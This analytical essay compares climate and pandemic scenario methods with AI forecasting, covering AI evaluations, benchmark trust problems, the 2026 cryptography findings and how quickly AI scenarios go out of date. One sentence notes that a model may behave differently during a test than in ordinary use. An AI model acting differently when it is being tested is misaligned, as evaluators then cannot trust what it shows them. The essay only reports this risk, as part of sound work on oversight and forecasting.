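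*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes in CFC-11 as polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012 (Science News, *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*).

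According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, investigators and journalists had meanwhile reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019.

Gases leave a physical record that no emitter controls. A factory owner who falsifies the accounts can't change what a measuring station in another country detects. The measurements showed that the official production figures were wrong, but the increase took more than five years to become a published finding, and the stations couldn't identify which industry was responsible or locate the rest of the increase. CO2 is harder to trace because plants and oceans exchange so much of it with the air.

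### What outsiders can measure about AI

AI systems' abilities leave no trace in the air, but the equipment behind them is hard to hide. Outsiders could combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where data centres are, how fast they grow and how much cooling equipment they have | Which chips are inside and what they compute |
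| Chip sales | Roughly how much computing power exists and who bought it | Who rents it, and where resold or smuggled chips end up |
| Energy use | About how many chips of a given type a site could run | Which chips it has, and whether they train new models or serve customers |
| Outside testing | What a particular model can do under test conditions | What a company's untested models can do |

Each source is more useful in combination with the others. A data centre that draws 140 megawatts could run 100,000 H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If the site instead holds newer chips that do three times as much work with the same electricity, it has the computing power of 300,000 H100s. Sales records could show which figure is closer.

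Chip sales are probably the best available substitute for a measuring station, because both the buyer and the seller keep records, and a publicly traded chip maker that invents revenue commits fraud. But sales records show who owns the chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so outsiders can only estimate how many each developer uses.

Even an exact count of chips would leave a larger problem, which is that the same chips can produce a much better model once somebody improves the algorithm. A tonne of CO2, by contrast, warms the planet equally whoever emits it. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the most robust signals in AI forecasting, but note that computing power is necessary for capability, not sufficient. Physical evidence can therefore test a scenario's assumptions about data centres, or help to enforce a limit on the largest training runs,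 but it can't show whether AI has learned to do research.

Testing can come closer to answering that, but only if the developer lets outsiders test its best systems. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic checked each other's models for safety problems, an unusual step for rivals, but Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they used models already available to the public. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. The Government Office for Science expects evaluation to get harder as systems become more capable.

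### Unreleased models and flattering scores

AI companies have stronger systems than the public can use, though outsiders don't know how much stronger. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A released model can also have abilities that most customers can't use. OpenAI announced in September that it would release its Astra model, but it planned to limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

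The delay before release can distort the trend that outsiders see. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest, and the best internal models are six months ahead of the public ones. Their time horizon is then about 3.2 times as long. If the delay stays at six months, outsiders still see the correct growth rate. But if the delay grows from two months to six over a year, they see only eight months of progress in that year. Growth looks 4.7-fold instead of 10-fold, and a forecaster could mistake a change in release policy for a slowdown in AI progress.

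Information about AI's role in AI research is even harder to get. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative data, such as productivity figures and records of code changes, belong to AI companies. Much of the evidence that reaches outsiders comes from employees with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

Honest employees can also be wrong. In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason not to rely on employees' impressions.

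Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, were supposed to provide more objective evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe two episodes that damaged trust in them. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, which ranks chatbots by having people vote between their answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the one Meta released.

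Neither episode shows that anyone invented a score. OpenAI had an opportunity to prepare for the test, but that doesn't prove it did. Meta's score was real, but it came from a model the public couldn't download. The FrontierMath case matters beyond mathematics because Epoch AI, the group behind the test, also estimates how much computing power each company has. Outsiders rely on it to be independent in both roles.

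A company can inflate a score by choosing what to report. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of a model, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that score, it will mislead readers even though it reported the score accurately. Retesting the chosen version with new questions would remove most of the error. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with secret questions, run by organisations outside the AI companies. They also cite research in which outside evaluators often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported.

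### Scenario authors with money at stake

Some of the most influential descriptions of AI's future come from people who run AI companies. An AI company can benefit if investors believe its product will change almost everything, whereas an oil company benefits if people believe its product changes the world very little. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic have had to convince investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. The easiest story for a company leader to tell is therefore that progress will be very fast and that the company can manage the risks.

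The story may still be true. Some leaders also argue for measures that would cost their companies money, as Dario Amodei did when he proposed a legal waiting period before companies use new models for research. But such a law would slow rivals too, so we can't tell from the proposal whether his company would gain or lose overall. Checking the story's assumptions is more useful than guessing at its author's motives.

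Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, also started an AI investment fund. If such a fund owns shares that would rise in an AI boom, it can profit when readers come to expect one. The usual reply is that investors have a reason to be accurate, because they lose money if they believe a false forecast. Sarma and colleagues similarly count investment in AI as a robust signal because it reflects informed bets by people with "skin in the game", though they add that markets can be irrational and form bubbles.

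An investor's incentive to forecast accurately depends on when they can sell. Suppose a fund pays $100 for a share that will be worth $150 if its forecast is right and $60 if it is wrong. A fund that has to wait for the outcome loses $40 if the forecast is wrong, so it has a strong reason to be careful. But if an essay persuades other investors and pushes the price to $120, a fund that sells immediately makes $20 whether or not the forecast is right. Authors should therefore disclose when they can sell as well as what they own.

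Markets also reward only some kinds of foresight. A fund can make a fortune by correctly predicting demand for chips, but it would have trouble collecting on a correct prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe. Its profits are therefore weak evidence of how well its manager judges that risk.

Authors who own no shares in AI companies may still depend on those companies for evidence. The Government Office for Science has nothing to sell, but it cites an Anthropic press release for its claim that AI systems crossed critical risk thresholds in 2025. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet they used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of their text, which researchers then checked and revised. This shows how hard full independence has become, though they disclose it at the start and it is not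 evidence of bias.

### When openness is dangerous

AI research sometimes produces results that attackers could use, whereas climate researchers can usually publish data such as temperature records without worrying about who will read them.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave some details of the cryptographic weaknesses, which each company had found separately. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

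Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

Publication also makes results easier to check, though some are much easier than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for the full attack on the weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem means what people think it means.

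The public has to rely on people who have seen more of the December findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is "new" and "valid". His confirmation is useful because it comes from outside the companies, although his centre had received its briefing from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Intelligence agencies may prefer to keep a weakness secret so that they can exploit it, but the NSA told operators of national security systems to change their encryption immediately, which makes its warning more credible.

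Partial disclosure has its own drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. People knew that something was wrong, but not which systems were vulnerable or how soon anyone could attack them.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that companies should be careful when disclosing weaknesses in systems that people use. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She credits decades of open research and attempted attacks for the strength of modern cryptography. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's future.

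Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument to defend continued testing. It does support that, but the restrictions also prevent most cryptographers from doing the open checking she values. For a while, defenders may need secrecy more than extra scrutiny. The case for secrecy weakens over time, because attackers may find the same flaws while independent experts still can't study them.

The missing dates are a particular loss for forecasters, who could use a date for each discovery to estimate how quickly AI is improving at cryptography and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. But exact dates might also help a rival work out which model made the discovery. A reasonable compromise would be to give the dates to a trusted outside body now and publish them once most important systems have moved to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the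 first half of 2027, but many other organisations will probably take longer.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a method to protect the public or to keep an advantage over competitors. An inspector with access to the method could judge whether publishing it would be dangerous. For some attacks, this access may be unnecessary, because an outsider could create a new cryptographic key and challenge the company to break it. Breaking the key would prove that the attack works without revealing how.

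### Sharing methods when the data stay private

Climate researchers publish the numbers in their scenarios, run many models on the same inputs and compare the results. AI forecasters can copy most of this. A model of AI progress can't help anyone break encryption, so its code and assumptions can be public. Several teams could run their models with the same figures for chips, investment and research speed. If AI automates research in 2028 in one model and in 2035 in another, the difference must come from the models, and the teams can look for the equation that causes it.

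Sarma and colleagues find that most influential AI forecasting models each come from a single team or person, and that independent researchers haven't yet systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. They want these models to get the same kind of scrutiny as climate models.

Comparing models won't reveal an error in the data they share. Suppose AI companies report that AI makes their programmers 1.5 times as fast, when the true figure is 2. The AI Futures Project's method, which extends the trend in the speed-up minus 1, would then start from 0.5 instead of 1. All models that used the method with that figure would be one doubling behind, however closely they agreed. Climate modellers can check their results against independent temperature measurements, but AI forecasters need someone to check the companies' figures at the source.

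Companies could disclose useful information without publishing everything. Sarma and colleagues suggest that they could share data on AI's role in research with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. They expect individual companies to be reluctant, since sharing first could help competitors or attract regulators, so governments may have to arrange it. To be useful, the body collecting the data would need to test the best internal models as well as the released ones, record when each model reached a given level, and choose its own questions. It could then publish totals and dates while keeping dangerous methods secret. It could also use data on chip sales and energy use to detect whether a company had failed to report a large training run.

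Until such a body exists, scenario writers can at least stop assuming that the best public model is the best model that exists. They could give each scenario two starting points, one based on released systems and the other on internal systems several months ahead, and check whether their conclusions change.

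## When the subject changes faster than the scenarios

Climate researchers can spend several years reviewing, checking and comparing a shared set of scenarios because the climate changes slowly. AI could change so much over the same period that a set of AI scenarios would be out of date before anyone used it.

### How long a climate round takes

Work on the emissions data for the previous ScenarioMIP round started in 2015, and the final climate model runs came in 2020. Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that the scenarios were somewhat outdated by then, because several of the years they projected had already passed. Researchers who study floods or harvests had to wait for the climate results, so the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts made only limited use of the new scenarios.

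The current round has moved faster:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | First meeting, in Reading, England |
| September 2023 | Two webinars on the first ideas |
| Late 2023 | Review of a draft by about 80 advisers |
| May 2024 | Open review by scientists and other users |
| September 2024 | Start of work on emissions and land use |
| April 2026 | Publication of the final design |
| Spring 2026 | Planned start of the first climate model runs |
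| June 2026 | Planned start of further runs |

Much of the work is making data from different sources fit together. Integrated assessment models start from slightly different estimates of today's emissions, so the organisers harmonise the emissions paths, adjusting each one to start from the same historical figure. Otherwise two scenarios could diverge only because two teams disagreed about past emissions. For this round the organisers used emissions data up to 2023 and asked modellers to stay close to current trends for 2024 and 2025. After the climate models have run, impact researchers must convert the results from a coarse grid to local conditions and correct known errors, such as a model that always makes a region too dry.

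Running the climate models accounts for little of the delay, so faster computers would hardly shorten it. The organisers expected the first runs to take about three months. Discussion and review took 15 months before the modellers started, and producing and checking the emissions data took about another year and a half.

### How quickly a scenario ages

A rough way to measure ageing is to ask how much the main quantity in a scenario changes while people are producing it. If the quantity doubles every d months, then over five years

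change = 2^(60 ÷ d)

For AI, the obvious quantity is the time horizon, which METR measures mostly on software tasks. At the latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 17 times in five years.

| Quantity | Pace | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 in the air | From about 414 to 427 parts per million, 2020 to 2025 | 1.03-fold |
| Solar capacity | 40% a year, as in the years before 2016 | 5.4-fold |
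| AI's time horizon, older trend | Doubling every 7 months | About 380-fold |
| AI's time horizon, latest trend | Doubling every 3.6 months | About 100,000-fold |

The last two rows show how quickly a scenario goes out of date. They are not forecasts of AI, and nobody knows whether either pace will last five years. A 100,000-fold increase from 27 hours would mean a single task lasting about 1,400 working years, which METR could hardly test.

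The comparison with CO2 also exaggerates the difference, because CO2 concentration belongs to the physical half of a climate scenario. Solar power is a fairer comparison. At the latest pace, AI's time horizon grows 5.4-fold in about nine months, so an AI scenario that takes nine months to produce becomes about as outdated as the solar part of a climate scenario that takes five years.

A scenario can allow for growth and still be wrong if it assumes the wrong growth rate. If its writers assume that AI's time horizon doubles every 7 months and it actually doubles every 3.6, the true horizon will be three times their figure after one year and about 270 times after five. A climate scenario that assumed CO2 would rise at half its recent rate would understate the concentration by only 1.5% after five years. The delay would also do its users little harm, because the climate scenarios hardly differ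 before 2030.

### How AI scenarios have aged

The British Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. In the meantime, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors, and the US government shifted its priority from safety to growth. The Office replaced the scenarios on 15 June 2026, 14 months after publishing them.

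The evidence in the set aged faster than the critical uncertainties, so the office rewrote all of the evidence but hardly changed the uncertainties. The new set is also more durable because it describes outcomes in 2030, such as which mental tasks people still do better than AI, instead of following individual models that would soon be obsolete. Its evidence is already ageing, however. By November, METR's time horizon, measured on new tasks, was about twice the figure in the set.

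CFG worked faster, from August 2024 to April 2025, and revised its scenarios along the way to keep up with events. Its first list of 25 parameters included the outcome of the November 2024 US presidential election, which became known about three months after the project began.

*AI 2027* has revised its forecasts much more often. Besides AGI, it gives dates for two earlier milestones. An "Automated Coder" is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human ones without AI.

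| Date of estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

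All the dates before November 2026 are medians. They moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In both periods, Kokotajlo's median moved by roughly three months for every month that passed.

The reasons varied. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved the date for AGI back by two years in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the project's own forecasting model. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to an impressive new AI model. After seeing that model, Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They found that all three methods gave similar dates.

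The largest surprise came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI's contribution now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. By that measure, reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of the project's model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. All the writers now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

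### Scoring the predictions

The AI Futures Project also grades *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, a milestone that the story places 20 months after publication would take 31 months. The scenario had predicted that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had placed the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

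In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the score to between 70% and 90%. The scenario's prediction that Chinese models would trail American ones by six months was about right, as the project now estimates seven. But in the chapter for mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, and this doesn't seem to have happened.

These scores depend a lot on how the project calculates them. Seven of the 15 predictions for 2025 concerned computing power. The average score is 75% if each prediction counts equally, but about 60% if each category does. METR's time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace on the project's published chart, because the chart contained an error.

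The *AI 2027* team also chose how to grade its own scenario, so outside grading would be more convincing. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) provides this for Aschenbrenner's essay. It finds three of eight major predictions on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

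Scores can become outdated too. A planner who trusted the August score would have expected AI to stay somewhat behind the scenario, but by November AI was ahead on the measure the writers consider most important for their forecasts.

### Scenarios every few months

The pandemic is a good test of whether shared scenarios have to be slow. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked several teams to run their own models on the same scenarios, as ScenarioMIP does. Its projections could also change the outcome, because people who hear that a wave is coming may get vaccinated or stay at home.

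*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 rounds of projections, 14 of which the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. The organisers usually created the four scenarios in each round by combining high and low answers to two questions, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how contagious a new variant would be. Between four and nine teams then projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks.

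The hub's scenarios took between 3 and 86 days to design, with a median of about a month (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024, *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*). The hub released its results an average of five weeks later. A typical round therefore took about ten weeks, compared with nearly three years for the current ScenarioMIP round. At its latest pace, AI's time horizon would grow by about half in ten weeks.

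Even this was sometimes too slow. The Omicron variant appeared while the teams were working on Round 10 and made the scenarios useless, so the hub never released that round. In seven of the 14 released rounds, a variant that the organisers hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection period.

While the assumptions held, the 95% ranges of the combined projections included the real number of cases 79% of the time, which is short of 95% but far better than the 40% for a typical single model. This was partly because the hub's method preserved the disagreement between models. If one model projects 1,000 hospital admissions and another projects 5,000, their average is 3,000, which is unlikely under either model. The hub's method treats both 1,000 and 5,000 as possible, so the combined range includes both.

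The combined projections were 39% to 58% more accurate than assuming that current levels would continue, depending on the outcome measured. But they were less accurate than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. They were also poor at anticipating changes of direction. They correctly identified whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and recognised only 24% of the increases, which are what hospitals most need warning of. These figures cover only the weeks and scenarios that turned out closest to reality, so they measure the quality of the models more than the usefulness of a whole round.

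The hub learned from its mistakes with the Delta wave. It missed the wave's timing and size even though it was roughly right about how contagious the variant was. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The hub did much better with the first Omicron wave, when it had early data from South Africa. From then on, the organisers stopped trying to guess the next variant and used one of their two questions to cover a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity. All the later scenarios stayed valid for as long as Howerton and colleagues could check them.

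AI scenario writers could copy that idea directly. Nobody can say what the next breakthrough will be, but every set of scenarios could include one in which an unspecified advance doubles the pace of progress. That scenario would remain usable whether the advance came from a better algorithm or from AI systems doing the research.

Copying the whole hub for AI would be harder. Epidemiologists had decades of experience with models of infection, and hospitals reported admissions every week. Waves came every few months, so the teams could check their projections against what happened and try again. AI forecasters have fewer independent models, and companies hold much of the best data. But the method does spread once somebody has built it. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* describes how a European hub adopted the American methods in 2022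 and completed four rounds that year with nine teams. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* presents shared software for running such hubs, which would probably have allowed an earlier start in 2020.

Two of the American hub's rounds directly informed the September 2022 recommendation to offer updated boosters to a wide range of ages. So a shared set of scenarios can be produced quickly and still be useful to decision-makers, provided that the teams already have models and an organisation to coordinate them.

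### The central banks' climate scenarios

Some climate scenarios are also updated much more often than ScenarioMIP's. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks and regulators use to test how climate change and climate policy could affect loans and investments. It released its first set in June 2020 and new versions in June 2021, September 2022, November 2023 and November 2024, or one every 13 months on average.

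The network saves time by building on existing work. It uses established integrated assessment models and the SSPs, estimates warming with a simple climate model, and keeps most of its scenarios from one version to the next while updating policies, prices and economic data. A government's net-zero pledge can therefore appear in the scenarios about a year later.

Speed also made the network vulnerable to an error. For the November 2024 version, it adopted a new estimate of the economic damage from warming, which *Nature* had published only seven months earlier. In 2025 other economists showed that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly affected the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss of world income in 2100 under high emissions fell from about 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

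The paper had passed peer review, so waiting for publication wasn't enough to catch the problem. Other researchers needed time to obtain the data and rerun the calculations, and their criticism appeared more than a year after the paper. On ScenarioMIP's timetable, the criticism would probably have appeared before anyone finished using the estimate.

### Keeping scenarios current

As one remedy for this delay, climate researchers already use simple models that imitate large ones. For the IPCC's last assessment, they adjusted simple climate models to reproduce the large models' results, then used them to estimate warming for scenarios that no Earth system model had run. This works because the same physics applies in every scenario. AI has no large, trusted model to imitate. Even if it had one, imitation would remove only a small part of the delay, because computing takes up only a few months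 of the climate timetable.

AI forecasters have simple models that they can rerun within days. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs from their existing model that matched the observed 1.7-fold speed-up. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But the model had put the chance of that speed-up at less than 4%, so it was probably wrong about something. The February date also depends entirely on the unusual runs that fit. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave later dates, mostly between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

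Dating each version is an easier improvement. CFG gives April 2025 as the cutoff for its content, so readers know which events it could not have included. Versions are most useful when the definitions stay the same. In 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its methods and its main milestone, and in August it clarified that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Each change was reasonable, but together they make it hard to tell how much the forecasts changed because of new evidence. Publishing a forecast for one fixed milestone alongside any new ones would solve this.

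Scenario writers also need a rule for when to stop using a scenario. Climate researchers had no such rule for the most extreme emissions path. Critics were questioning its plausibility by 2017, but ScenarioMIP did not drop it until the current set. When Howerton and colleagues evaluated the COVID-19 hub, they treated a round's scenarios as invalid once an unanticipated variant accounted for half of all infections. AI scenario writers could set a similar threshold before they publish.

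The threshold has to allow for measurement error, which for time horizons could be as much as a factor of 2.3. If a scenario assumes a doubling every 7 months and the real time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, nearly nine months pass before the two differ by more than that factor. By then the real time horizon has grown more than fivefold. A rule based on the growth rate would probably trigger sooner, because these errors affect the doubling time much less.

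Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. They want scenarios revised after events such as AI completing several-week software projects, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time, as financial analysts do. They also recommend that the evidence required depend on the decision. New AI capabilities should prompt a review of security measures, while changes to employment policy can wait for effects on the labour market.

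On the current trend, their example could occur around May 2027. If a project of several weeks means at least 80 hours of work, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to that length in about six months. If the British government again replaced its scenarios after 14 months, the next set would come out in August. With a trigger, officials would know three months earlier that they needed to revise their plans.

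AI fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, so officials would still have to decide how reliable it must be before the trigger counts. Another proposed trigger, AI automating more than half of AI research, depends on data that companies may not share. Triggers also save little time if nobody is ready to respond, because officials who start recruiting experts after a trigger is met could easily lose the three months they gained.

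### What shorter review loses

ScenarioMIP's long review gave people outside the core group a chance to object. Its organisers received many comments over two rounds and enlarged their steering committee to include more points of view. A small team that revises its forecast in a few days can't run such a review. In November, Lifland and colleagues warned that their modelling might contain errors, but published anyway because they considered the matter urgent. They thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions, but readers had to take that on trust for the time being.

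Frequent revision also makes results harder to compare. If 1,000 studies use the same set of scenarios over ten years, a researcher can combine all of them. If a new version appears every three months and the studies are spread evenly, only 25 use each version. Similarly, a bank that tests its loans against each new version may not know whether its expected losses rose because it made riskier loans or because the scenarios changed.

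Reviewing different parts of a scenario at different speeds would reduce both losses. Researchers recently updated the SSPs' population and economic figures while keeping the five stories. The British critical uncertainties also changed very little over three years of rapid progress. AI scenario writers could therefore hold a long public review of their questions, definitions and main stories every two or three years, and update the starting figures and growth rates every few months.

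The frequent updates would still need checking, and the COVID-19 hub shows how to do some of it quickly. Its teams worked separately at the same time, so one team's programming mistake could stand out when the organisers compared the results. This comparison would not reveal a mistake that all the teams shared, such as an error in the AI companies' own figures, so an update based on a new and surprising figure should include a second result calculated without it. Planners could then see how much depends on that figure before anyone has had time to check it.
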